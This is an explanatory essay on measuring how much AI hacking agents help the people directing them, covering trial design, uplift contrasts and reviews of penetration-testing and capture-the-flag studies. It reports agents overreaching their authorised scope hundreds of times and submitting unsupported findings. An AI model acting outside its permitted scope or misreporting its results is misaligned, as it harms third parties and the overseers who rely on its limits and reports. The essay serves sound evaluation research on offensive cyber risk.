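# Measuring how much AI hacking agents help the people who direct them

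## Uplift, hacking agents and the people who direct them

A hacking agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands against a target computer and act on the results. The operator is the person who sets the agent's goals and may approve, correct or stop its work. Professional security testers already use agents this way, and so do some intruders. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review* mentions a real case of this, in which people intervened only at critical decision points.

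Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change that access to an AI system causes in what a person can achieve. AI developers and governments want to know how much uplift agents give their operators. Early studies measured uplift from chatbots, which could give advice but not act on it.

### Uplift and control groups

Suppose 100 people receive an agent and 60 of them break into a practice machine. The uplift might be large or zero, depending on how many of the 60 would have got in with ordinary tools. If 50 out of a control group of 100 comparable people without the agent also get in, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Testing the same people twice, first without the agent and then with it, is a poor substitute for a control group, because they learn from the first attempt.

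Each participant has two possible results, Y(1) with access and Y(0) without. Nobody can observe both, because a person who has done a task once is no longer new to it. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population is the average treatment effect, and a randomised trial is the standard way to estimate it. Random assignment makes access the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the gap between their average results estimates the effect. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, ran a harmless example at Microsoft. They randomly assigned 162 administrators to manage sign-in rules with or without an AI agent. Agent access raised accuracy by 48% and cut completion time by 43%. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the comparison is clear because the control group was other administrators doing the same tasks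 without the agent.

A hacking agent's effect on the performance of the person directing it may be positive, negative or zero. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, uses "treatment effect" rather than "uplift" as a main label. It also documents how loosely people use "uplift". OpenAI, for instance, has applied the word to differences between successive model versions, in comparisons with no human participants. The term remains common in research on misuse, and it is harmless as long as it is understood to include negative and zero effects.

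A trial can also count everyone who received access to the AI, including people who barely used it. It then estimates the effect of offering the AI (the intent-to-treat effect). If using the AI helps and some people don't use it, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it.

### What an intrusion consists of

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which currently lists fifteen tactics. A few of them are enough to outline an attack. During reconnaissance, attackers gather information for planning, such as which machines a company exposes to the internet and what software those machines run. Initial access means getting into the network, often through one weak machine or one stolen password. The first machine they get into may hold nothing of interest, so the attackers use it as a base to reach others, which is called lateral movement.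 Then they collect the data they came for and copy it out of the network (exfiltration).

Actual hacking attempts return to earlier stages. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Automation* that a password or a newly discovered service can confirm one weakness and also open a new path. The stages matter for measurement because help with one may be worth nothing if the attempt fails at the next. For example, a perfect map of a network doesn't help someone steal anything if they can't get in.

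Researchers cannot let participants attack strangers' networks, so they use two formats from the security industry. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. Participants prove that they broke in by producing the flag. This makes scoring simple, which is one reason CTFs became common benchmarks for AI agents. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The owner sets the scope, which defines the permitted targets, and acting against any other target is overreach.

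An operator can contribute more in a penetration test than in a CTF. A penetration tester has to choose which leads to pursue and how far, judge whether the evidence supports a reportable finding, and stay within scope. A CTF's designers settle most of this beforehand. So if a trial on CTFs finds that the operator adds little, the result may be due to the format and may not apply to penetration tests.

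### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file or contact another computer. To let it act, developers build a scaffold around it, which is software that supplies tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models from systems, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

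A hacking agent works in a simple loop. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of general coding agents on penetration-testing tasks, describes it roughly as inspecting files or a website, writing code, executing commands, observing the output and revising. The scaffold passes each result back to the model, which produces the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps.

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This is more useful for measuring uplift because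 it leaves open how much the person does. A trial of supervised agents needs to vary how independent the agent is, but OpenAI's definition makes independence a requirement.

The scaffold deserves as much attention as the model. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but produced working data-selection rules in a strong one. That task is unrelated to hacking, but there is no obvious reason to expect hacking to be different. A trial result therefore applies to the model in the scaffold tested, not to the model in general.

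### One exercise done three ways

In an invented exercise, participants in a closed training lab can reach a web server running an out-of-date program. A file server holds the flag and accepts connections only from the web server. The file server's fictional administrator has left its password in a notes file on the web server. A printer on the same network is off limits.

In the chat condition, the participant can ask a model questions but must carry out its suggestions herself. She runs a scanning tool, pastes the output into the chat window and asks what it means. The model identifies the out-of-date program and suggests a command. She types it, gets an error because she is in the wrong folder, pastes the error back and tries again. The model has only what she pastes, so it can't use the notes file if she overlooks it or doesn't think it worth mentioning.

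In the directed-agent condition, she writes one instruction: find the flag, these two machines are in scope, leave the printer alone. Within minutes, the agent scans, gets into the web server and starts reading files. Then it spends a long time guessing passwords for the file server. She remembers a notes file from the output and tells the agent to look there. Later the agent proposes scanning the whole network for other machines, and she refuses because the scan would include the printer. Her hint and her refusal are both interventions, the term for anything the operator contributes after the first instruction, including an approval or a stop.

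In the autonomous condition, the agent gets the same instruction and runs without human input until it stops. It may find the notes file by itself, or it may scan the printer or keep guessing passwords until time runs out.

An unaided condition, with ordinary tools and no AI, would complete the set.

| Who does it | Chat condition | Directed-agent condition | Autonomous condition |
|---|---|---|---|
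| Sets goal and scope | The task, as the participant reads it | The operator, within the task | The task, as written |
| Chooses the next step | The participant, with advice | The agent, unless the operator overrules it | The agent |
| Runs commands and reads output | The participant | The agent; the operator may read along | The agent |
| Notices a dead end | The participant, or the model if she describes it | Either | The agent, if at all |
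| Keeps within scope | The participant | Both | The agent and any limits in the scaffold |
| Calls the work finished | The participant | The operator | The agent, or the clock |

Hacking agents take over almost all of the labour but only some of the decisions. Data from ordinary programming show the same split. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which commands to run, what code to write). Each instruction led to around ten actions. A model classified the decisions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are approximate, and the split may be different for hacking.

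Security testers themselves have largely left the chat window. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, of whom 159 had used language-model tools in the previous year. Only 8.8% of those users relied mainly on a conversational interface. The survey sorts their habits into four modes, by how people and models share decisions and execution:

- local assistance, the main mode of 18 users
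- subtask delegation (27 users)
- joint decision making (54 users)
- goal-level delegation (60 users), in which the person states the goal, scope and constraints, and the model plans and executes under supervision

The respondents came through security communities and personal contacts, so keen users are probably over-represented. Even so, the chat condition now seems a poor match for how people in the field work. "A person directing an agent" also covers several different arrangements.

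### The operator as part of the treatment

Unlike a pill in a drug trial, an AI system is a treatment that varies with the person using it. This already happens in chat trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, drew on interviews about uplift studies, and many interviewees had noticed participants using the AI less than the researchers expected. But both groups in a chat trial still do the same job themselves. When an agent carries out the work, the control group hacks while the other group supervises the agent. Random assignment still balances the groups, but supervising requires different abilities, such as stating a goal well, recognising a dead end in someone else's work and knowing when to say no. The trial therefore tests a combination of model, scaffold, operator and supervision rules, and the same agent can give a different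 result with different operators.

The programming data give an imperfect indication of how much the user's skill matters. Anthropic found that sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An expert's instruction also led to more than twice as many actions as a novice's. These results didn't come from a trial, and a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert than they are.

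People also scrutinise approval requests less as the requests pile up, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Supervision changes with experience as well. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and long-standing users did so in over 40%. Yet the long-standing users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped checking every step and were watching for trouble. Two participants with identical software and instructions may therefore supervise differently, and a trial that records only whether they had access to an agent will average over the difference.

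An operator's judgement about where to look is harder to isolate, but there are signs that it matters. SC Media reported tests in which agents did worse with a broad target than with a directed task. The cost per success was typically 2 to 2.5 times higher, which the researchers attributed to agents jumping between sites instead of pursuing promising leads. An operator can supply that direction, though these agents ran on 2025 models and newer models may need less of it.

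The most direct evidence comes from the trial that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their survey. Twenty people directed an agent against a practice network for eight hours, and the same agent also ran alone with the same testing budget. The agent scored 76 points alone, above the operators' average of about 66. But it never got past the machines facing the internet, whereas 13 of the 20 operators obtained findings on the internal network. Because this was a single autonomous run, and seven operators also failed to get inside, the agent's failure is only weak evidence of what it can do alone. Still, the trial shows that an agent can score well by itself while penetrating a network much less deeply than many operators do with the same tool.

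So an autonomous test no longer measures what a person with the agent can do. Its result can be too low, because a person would have spotted the notes file, or too high, if real operators interrupt good work, give muddled goals or stop too early. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues more generally that standalone tests are still worth running but measure something different from tests of people and AI together.

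Chat trials are also an unreliable guide to agents. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) found mostly insignificant uplift among 157 participants. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported that a newer model in an agent scaffold later solved the same exercises in under an hour each, with minimal human oversight.

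## Deciding which comparison to make

Researchers can compare people who direct an agent with people who have no AI, people who have a chatbot, or the agent working alone. These comparisons can give very different numbers for the same agent, and each is right for some purpose.

### Four potential outcomes

A single attempt consists of one person, a fresh copy of a practice network and eight hours, and it has four potential outcomes. Y(U) is the result if the person works unaided, Y(C) if she has a chatbot, Y(D) if she directs the agent, and Y(A) if the agent works alone. Each is 1 if the attempt captures the flag and 0 if it fails. As in a trial with two groups, researchers see only one of these outcomes for any attempt, so they assign attempts to the four conditions at random and compare the success rates, here called U, C, D and A.

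Y(A) doesn't depend on who the person is, so researchers can estimate A by running the agent many times without recruiting anybody. That makes A by far the cheapest of the four rates to estimate. For the same reason, D − A measures the effect of adding a person to an agent, which is not uplift in the strict sense.

The notation assumes that each condition stays the same throughout the trial, which is hard to guarantee. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had experience of such studies. One of them, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, described a publicly available model that had begun refusing many more requests after an update. If this happens halfway through a trial, Y(D) means something different for early and late participants.

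Suppose the success rates are 10% unaided, 20% with chat, 60% with a directed agent and 50% for the agent alone. In a second case, the agent alone succeeds only 5% of the time and the other rates stay the same. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Contrast | Formula | Question | If A = 50% | If A = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uplift | D − U | How much more can people do with the agent than with no AI? | 50 | 50 |
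| Agent increment | D − C | What does the agent add for people who already have a chatbot? | 40 | 40 |
| Operator increment | D − A | How much difference does it make that a person directs the agent? | 10 | 55 |
| Advantage of the pair | D − max(U, A) | Do the person and agent together beat the better of the two alone? | 10 | 50 |

Total uplift is 50 points in both cases because the formula doesn't include A, but the two agents pose different problems. The first would give people most of its benefit even if they only typed in the task, and one attacker could leave many copies running overnight. The second almost never breaks in by itself. Each success requires a person's attention, so the supply of competent operators limits the number of intrusions.

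The total uplift can also be written as a sum, D − U = (A − U) + (D − A). In the first case the 50 points are 40 + 10, and in the second they are −5 + 55. The operator increment, D − A, is larger than the total uplift whenever the agent alone does worse than the person alone. This doesn't mean the operator deserves more than all of the credit. Dividing credit fairly takes a different tool, such as Shapley values from game theory.

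A government that wants to know how far AI has changed what criminals can do needs the total uplift. The agent increment is more relevant to a company that already offers a chatbot and is considering releasing an agent. Evaluators can use the operator increment to judge whether tests without people can stand in for tests with them, and defenders can use it to judge whether to expect attacks that need little human attention. The last comparison is mainly useful to a security firm deciding whether to assign a tester, an agent or both.

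One policy can depend on more than one of these. OpenAI counts a model as having "High" cyber capability if it can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Autonomous runs give direct evidence about the first criterion. The second is about assistance, so it requires comparing people with and without the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

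In research on human-AI teams, complementarity means that a team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it through the errors that the person, the AI and the team each make. Studies that compare the team only with the unaided person can miss a failure to meet this demanding standard. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that earlier studies had found AI explanations improving a team's accuracy only when the AI alone would have outperformed the team.

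*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a formal definition in which the better member is chosen after averaging over all the cases. Suppose that the agent breaks into every target in one half of a test set and none in the other half, while unaided people succeed on none of the first half and 20% of the second. The averages are 50% and 10%, as in the first column of the table. A manager who gave each target to whichever was better at it would reach 60%, the same as the pair. So the pair's 10-point advantage over the agent alone might come from sorting the targets well, without any real collaboration on a target.

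### What "uplift" leaves open

Readers can't tell which row of the table a report of "50 points of uplift" refers to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects to the label "human uplift study" because it specifies neither the design nor the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. To specify an estimand fully, researchers have to name the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any conditioning variables before they collect data. Otherwise, they can choose the most interesting contrast afterwards.

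Uplift studies also differ in design more than their shared name suggests. The guidelines call for a strict statistical threshold (p below 0.005) for new causal claims. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Both aims are reasonable, but a description of how five people worked with an agent can't supply the D and U that a policy threshold needs.

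The guidelines offer a sentence template for checking a claim. For the invented example, the completed sentence would read roughly, "Among adults who have used a coding agent but never worked in security, being assigned a ready-installed agent raised the rate of capturing the flag within eight hours by 50 percentage points, compared with ordinary tools and no AI." Almost every phrase in that sentence reflects a choice that could have changed the number. A real report would also give a confidence interval and state where the result stops applying.

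### Novice or professional operators

Suppose the 10% and 60% success rates are for novices, and that professionals succeed 70% of the time unaided and 85% with the agent. Uplift is 50 points for novices and 15 for professionals. Professionals are still more dangerous per attempt, and they could not have shown 50 points of uplift because they had only 30 left to gain. With easier targets, their uplift would shrink towards zero. The guidelines call this a ceiling effect and warn against taking it to mean that the agent has no impact on other groups. Similar skill differences have appeared in chat trials. Aguirre and colleagues estimated an uplift of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on their easiest exercise, though their estimates were generally not statistically significant.

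Which group to recruit depends on the attacker the study is about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 and gives each scenario its own attacker, target and method, from phishing by an OC1 actor to espionage by an OC5 actor. A single average over all five grades would be hard to interpret because it would depend on how many people of each grade happened to sign up.

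Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students or security professionals. Paskov and colleagues note that these people have different motives and constraints from attackers. If a student gives up after three hours because the payment is fixed, we learn little about what a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars would do.

Under the guidelines, researchers should define the population by AI literacy as well as by expertise in the subject. Both matter in an agent trial, and a participant can easily have one without the other. A veteran penetration tester may never have supervised an agent, while a web developer with no security background may do it every day. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to get little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

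Another interviewee distinguished between how well people can use AI for a task now and how well they will use it a few years after release, when they have had practice. Release decisions usually depend on the second, but a trial on first-time operators measures only the first. Training the participants beforehand gets closer to the second, but the results then describe people who are unusual for now.

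### Whether older AI belongs in the baseline

For many people, the unaided condition no longer shows how they would work without the new model, because they already use language-model tools. Almost everyone in the survey by Yu and colleagues did. Taking those tools away for a day doesn't recreate the period before they existed, because people may have let some of their manual skills lapse.

It is also hard to remove AI help completely. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now build in AI, so a control group with "basic internet access" may receive AI help without looking for it. Participants may also consult a chatbot at home after a session. Either would raise U and make the total uplift look smaller than it is.

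Developers have to make a similar choice when they assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines: human performance, the models available at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. By their count, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they use.

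There is a decent argument for including older AI in the baseline. If attackers can already download an agent that gets them to 55%, withholding one that gets them to 60% achieves little, and comparing the new agent with no AI at all would hide this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes models that a company can withdraw from open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have copies. Open-weight models are therefore a more permanent part of the world that a new release enters.

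The argument against comparing each model only with the previous one is that small increases add up. Suppose that five successive releases raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, then to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Each developer can truthfully report a 10-point increase over the previous model, and nobody reports the total increase of 50 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems by predefined criteria within a stable baseline.

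A trial can make both comparisons by including two control groups, one with no AI and one with the best tools that were freely available before the release, but this takes more participants. If a trial can include only one, the agent increment (measured against the existing tools) suits a decision about a single release, and the total uplift (measured against no AI) suits a decision about how much risk to tolerate overall. In both cases, publishing each group's success rate along with the differences lets later studies calculate other comparisons.

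Reporting success rates also keeps ratios from misleading readers. An agent that raises success from 10% to 60% and one that raises it from 1% to 6% both multiply it by six, but the first adds ten times as many successes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point with deaths, noting that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks.

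### Installing and paying for the agent

Researchers usually don't want to lose time to software problems, so they are likely to give participants a working agent and a paid account. This makes sense if the question is what a working agent can do for people, but some would-be attackers never get an agent set up. Sperisen and colleagues describe the exercises their agents solved as within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, and they accept that some non-technical people may find installing it daunting.

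Suppose the trial offers the agent but leaves installation to the participants, and 70% of them get it running. Those people succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as unaided participants. The group's success rate is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the offer raises success by 35 points rather than 50. Dividing 35 by 0.7, the share who used the agent, recovers the 50-point effect for people able to install it, which the guidelines call the complier average causal effect. This division is valid only if the offer makes no difference to people who fail to install the agent. That assumption fails if, for example, someone loses four of her eight hours to installation errors.

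The guidelines recommend reporting both figures. Installation is probably only a temporary barrier to misuse. Sperisen and colleagues say this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help people with the setup. Cost was also a minor barrier in their tests, at under $20 for all the exercises, but it could matter more for a target that takes many long runs.

Refusals raise the same issue. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a query. Refusals belong in the treatment if the aim is to judge a product with its safeguards. To learn what would happen if the safeguards failed, researchers need a version of the model that rarely refuses.

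### When the agent succeeds alone

If an agent captures the flag in 95% of unattended runs, an operator can add at most 5 percentage points. An operator increment near zero then reflects how easy the exercise is more than how much the operator can contribute. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag exercises may be close to this point, and they call for environments in which active defenders can detect the attack and respond. Harder targets would give the operator more room to improve the result, but they cost much more to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

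An evaluation could also keep the same targets and measure something other than success. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this for a harmless task, reproducing the computations in published papers, after agents had largely saturated a benchmark for it. In a small randomised study with 5 participants and 20 papers, people working with an agent finished faster and recovered better from obstacles than people working by hand. An operator might similarly change an agent's speed, cost or recovery from obstacles even when the success rate can't change.

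A trial that measures only success gives an operator no credit for restraining the agent, for example by preventing it from scanning somebody else's network. Yu and colleagues asked their survey respondents to imagine AI that could do all the technical work of a penetration test, and 85% would still keep a person involved. The reason they chose most often was control of risk and safety boundaries.

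### Whether autonomous runs make human trials unnecessary

Unattended runs are cheap and quick, and researchers can repeat them whenever a new model appears. A human trial takes months, and the model may be obsolete before it ends. One argument for skipping the trial is that what the agent achieves alone (A) is a lower bound on what operators achieve with it (D). An operator can always start the agent and leave, and anything more they do only adds to the result. On this argument, if A is already alarming, researchers don't need to recruit anyone.

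Sperisen and colleagues make roughly this argument. They ran the agents themselves, using simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and concluded that people without expertise could now solve the same exercises. This is a good argument that novices *can* solve them, but either of its two premises can be false.

The first premise holds only if an ordinary operator who starts the agent and leaves would get what the researchers got, and she may not. Researchers choose the model, set up the scaffold, pay for the runs and write a clear task. Sperisen and colleagues also had to work around processes that had hung. This is a small job, but a novice who doesn't notice the problem may return to find that the agent has done nothing for six hours. Luck also affects the result. The lone agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues had only one run, and a second might have gone much worse. A lower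 bound has to come from the average of many runs, including every failed run.

The second premise rests on a confusion between what operators could do and what they actually do. Leaving the agent alone is one of an operator's options, so the best strategy must do at least as well as A, provided the set-up is the same. The average operator may do worse, because people can insist on a wrong theory or take an hour to approve a command. If the agent succeeded 75% of the time alone and 60% of the time when directed, the operator increment would be −15 points, and using A in place of D would give a total uplift of 65 points instead of 50.

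This is a realistic worry, since *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that human-AI teams fail to beat their best member in 70% of studies. The paper's theory covers rules for combining two separate judgments and excludes interactive work, so it doesn't predict what happens when somebody supervises a hacking agent for eight hours. The trial by Yu and colleagues is closer to that case, and its result depends on which outcome is measured. A was above D on total score but below it on reaching the internal network.

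Someone assessing misuse might reply that average operators don't matter, because attackers learn, and those who interfere less with the agent will soon notice that they do better. That is a fair reply if the question is about the worst case or the next few years, but it doesn't help estimate what people achieve with the agent today.

Even a sound lower bound can show that D is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. If a company has decided that a 40% success rate is unacceptable and the agent reaches 50% alone, D is already above the company's limit. If the agent reaches 5% alone, D could be 6% or, as in the second invented case, 60%. A low autonomous score is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe to release, and a human trial is most useful when the score is low.

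The autonomous rate also contains no information about U. Sperisen and colleagues could call the change large because participants in the earlier chat trial had almost never finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Without those results, they could not have ruled out that the agents succeeded only because the exercises were easy.

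## What studies of people and agents on the same targets found

The trial by Yu and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how much an agent helps a person, because it randomly assigned people to direct an agent or work without AI. Other researchers have entered agents in contests against people, or had a person help an agent after it failed. None of these studies ran all four conditions on the same targets with random assignment, so each can estimate only some of the differences between conditions.

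### Directing an agent compared with working unaided

Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and paired those with similar records. In each pair, one person chosen at random directed an agent for eight hours, and the other worked for the same time without any AI. Pairing is useful in a trial this small. It put three of the six participants with extensive real-world experience in each group, whereas simple randomisation would have put at least five of them in the same group nearly one time in five.

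Each participant attacked a separate copy of the same practice network. They knew its entry address and the authorised scope, but not which machines it contained or what vulnerabilities those machines had. At first they could reach only the machines facing the internet. They had to break into one of these before they could reach the office, operations and core networks behind a firewall. The operators used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing.

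The researchers split participants' written reports into separate findings, then removed duplicates and claims that the evidence didn't support. This left 128 findings across the whole trial. Two experts independently scored each one, from 1 point for information with no demonstrated harm to 8 points for complete control of a system. They agreed on 115 of the 128, and a third expert helped settle the rest. The researchers also ran the same agent once without an operator.

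| Outcome | Unaided (20 people) | Directing the agent (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Made findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Overreached at least once | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total acts of overreach | 8 | 505 | 73 |

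The total uplift was 39 points on the mean score and 50 percentage points on the share reaching the internal network. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the operator beat the unaided partner on both score and number of findings, so a few exceptional operators can't account for the uplift. If the agent made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the internal-network one would occur by chance in about 3 of every 1,000 trials of this size (this calculation ignores the pairing).

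The operators reported more findings than the unaided group but padded their reports only slightly more, even though an agent can write up trivial observations with little effort. The experts rejected 25.5% of the operators' claimed findings as unsupported, compared with about 19% of the unaided group's. Findings in the top two severity grades made up 78% of the gap in mean scores.

The best single score still came from someone working unaided. The unaided group also made 16 findings that no operator made, 11 of them in the top two grades. One reason may be that the agent led its operators to try the same route. Twelve of the 13 operators who got inside the network came in through the same web application. Two of the three unaided participants who got inside went through a network gateway instead, and no operator succeeded that way.

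The trial had 20 operators but only one network, and nearly all their deeper success depended on one application in it. If that application had been secure, their success rate might have been far below 65%, so the 50-point uplift is less robust than the 3-in-1,000 figure suggests. The trial is good evidence of how similar testers would do with this agent on this network, but much weaker evidence of how they would do on another network.

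The three unaided participants who got inside made findings on 8.0 systems on average, and the 13 operators who got inside made findings on 7.8. These similar averages don't show that the agent adds nothing once someone is inside, because randomisation made only the full groups of 20 comparable. The three were probably among the strongest people in their group, while the 13 probably included people who would never have got in unaided.

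All 40 participants had tested networks before, so the trial can't show what an agent does for a beginner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner for almost a year. She was a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors, with about six years of experience in systems engineering but none in penetration testing. She used an agent framework called CAI to attempt five challenges from an Austrian national contest and solved four. She failed the fifth after ten hours and about 20 different attempts.

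Her comparison group was 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges and reported their own results in an online survey. Only 31% of them said they had no experience using AI in their work. Nobody knows how the student would have done unaided, so the study doesn't estimate any of the contrasts. But it shows that a technically able newcomer could direct an agent to a solution, even with the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025.

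### Agents alone compared with people

An agent that works alone can enter the same contest as people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026, later retitled *From Assistance to Autonomy*) describes such a contest, a 24-hour university CTF with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. These participants still ran the commands and submitted the flags themselves, which is close to the chat condition.

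The researchers combined four agents with the three Claude models to make 12 autonomous configurations, and gave them the same challenges. Each configuration had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. The strongest solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model fees.

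Second place slightly overstates how well the agents did, because it is the best result out of 12. The weakest configuration scored 300, and someone choosing one in advance might have chosen badly. Still, the top score doesn't look like a fluke, since Claude Code scored 4,600 with the same model. The ranking also depends on how skilled the other competitors were. Most of the contestants in the study were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered a CTF before.

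Tang and colleagues argue that people often limited how well the assistant performed. Many contestants gave it too little context, while the best agents wrote their own prompts for the same models and beat most of the teams. This is plausible, but the agents also had software that let them run commands directly, while contestants had to carry output back and forth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person. A contestant directing one of those agents might have beaten both the agents working alone and the contestants using the assistant, but the contest did not test this.

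The researchers also report no comparison with contestants who had no AI, so the study can't show how much the chat assistant helped. It gives at most a rough idea of A − C, the gap between an agent alone and people with a chatbot. The estimate is rough because the scoreboard ranks whole teams and more than half of the contestants were outside the study.

Professionals are a harder test for an agent than students. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten of them $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a live network of about 8,000 machines in a large university's computer science department. The researchers also built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which one model assigns tasks to others and a separate step tries to reproduce each weakness before reporting it. They ran two versions with different models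 and counted only the first ten hours, to match the professionals' time.

The better version of the agent came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine. The other came seventh, ahead of five professionals. The total score added technical difficulty to severity, but the better version's rank depended little on this choice, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. Its reports were less reliable than most of the professionals'. The judges rejected 18% of its submissions and 45% of the other version's, but none from eight of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues accept that their sample of ten people and one run of each version is too small for meaningful hypothesis tests.

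ARTEMIS had no operator. A researcher watched each agent throughout, but only to stop it if it did something unsafe. The study therefore estimates A − U, the gap between an agent alone and a person alone, but not the operator increment, which must be added to A − U to get the total uplift. The estimate of A − U is approximate because the professionals had written instructions to work as they normally would, so their scores may include some help from AI tools.

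These results would help a security manager choose between a tester and an agent. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run and the better one cost $59, close to the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. But the results don't directly show how well a tester would do with ARTEMIS, which is probably the more attractive purchase.

### Adding a person to an agent

Yu and colleagues measured both D and A on the same network, but measured A in only one run. The operator increment in score was about −10 points. The lone agent failed to reach the internal network in that run, which is statistically compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95%. Even if we treat the operators' 65% success rate as exact, the increment for reaching the internal network could therefore be anywhere from +65 to −30 percentage points.

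The session logs are better evidence that people helped. The lone agent kept working on one web application and made 22 findings, none on internal machines. When one operator's agent stalled on the same application, the operator sent it to the application through which most of the successful operators got in, and it then reached the internal network. Another operator's agent reported that it had run out of options. The operator asked it to look more widely, and it broke into another machine and reached the internal network from there. A third operator accepted a similar report and stopped.

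These cases show how an operator can help, but not how often the agent would have recovered by itself. The differences between operators' scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Two operators whose agents each processed about 500 million tokens (small units of text) scored 12 and 135. That gap presumably reflects both skill and luck, and only repeated runs without an operator would show how much scores vary by luck alone. Model fees came to roughly $7.50 per operator, so 20 such runs would have cost about as much as paying one participant, plus the experts' time for scoring.

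Tang and colleagues tried what looks more like a direct test. They asked the developers of the winning agent to help it with the five challenges it had failed, an arrangement the paper calls "pair hacking". The agent did most of the work while a person watched and occasionally stepped in. It solved two more challenges, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have won the contest.

The extra 800 points are not an estimate of the operator increment. The developers retried only the failures and kept the successes, so the score could only go up. With a person directing it, the agent might have failed some of the 12 challenges it had solved alone, but the developers did not test this. The agent might also have done better on another attempt without help. If it had a 20% chance of solving each of the five challenges, it would have solved at least two about a quarter of the time. The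 operators had built the agent, so they were probably much better at directing it than an ordinary user would be.

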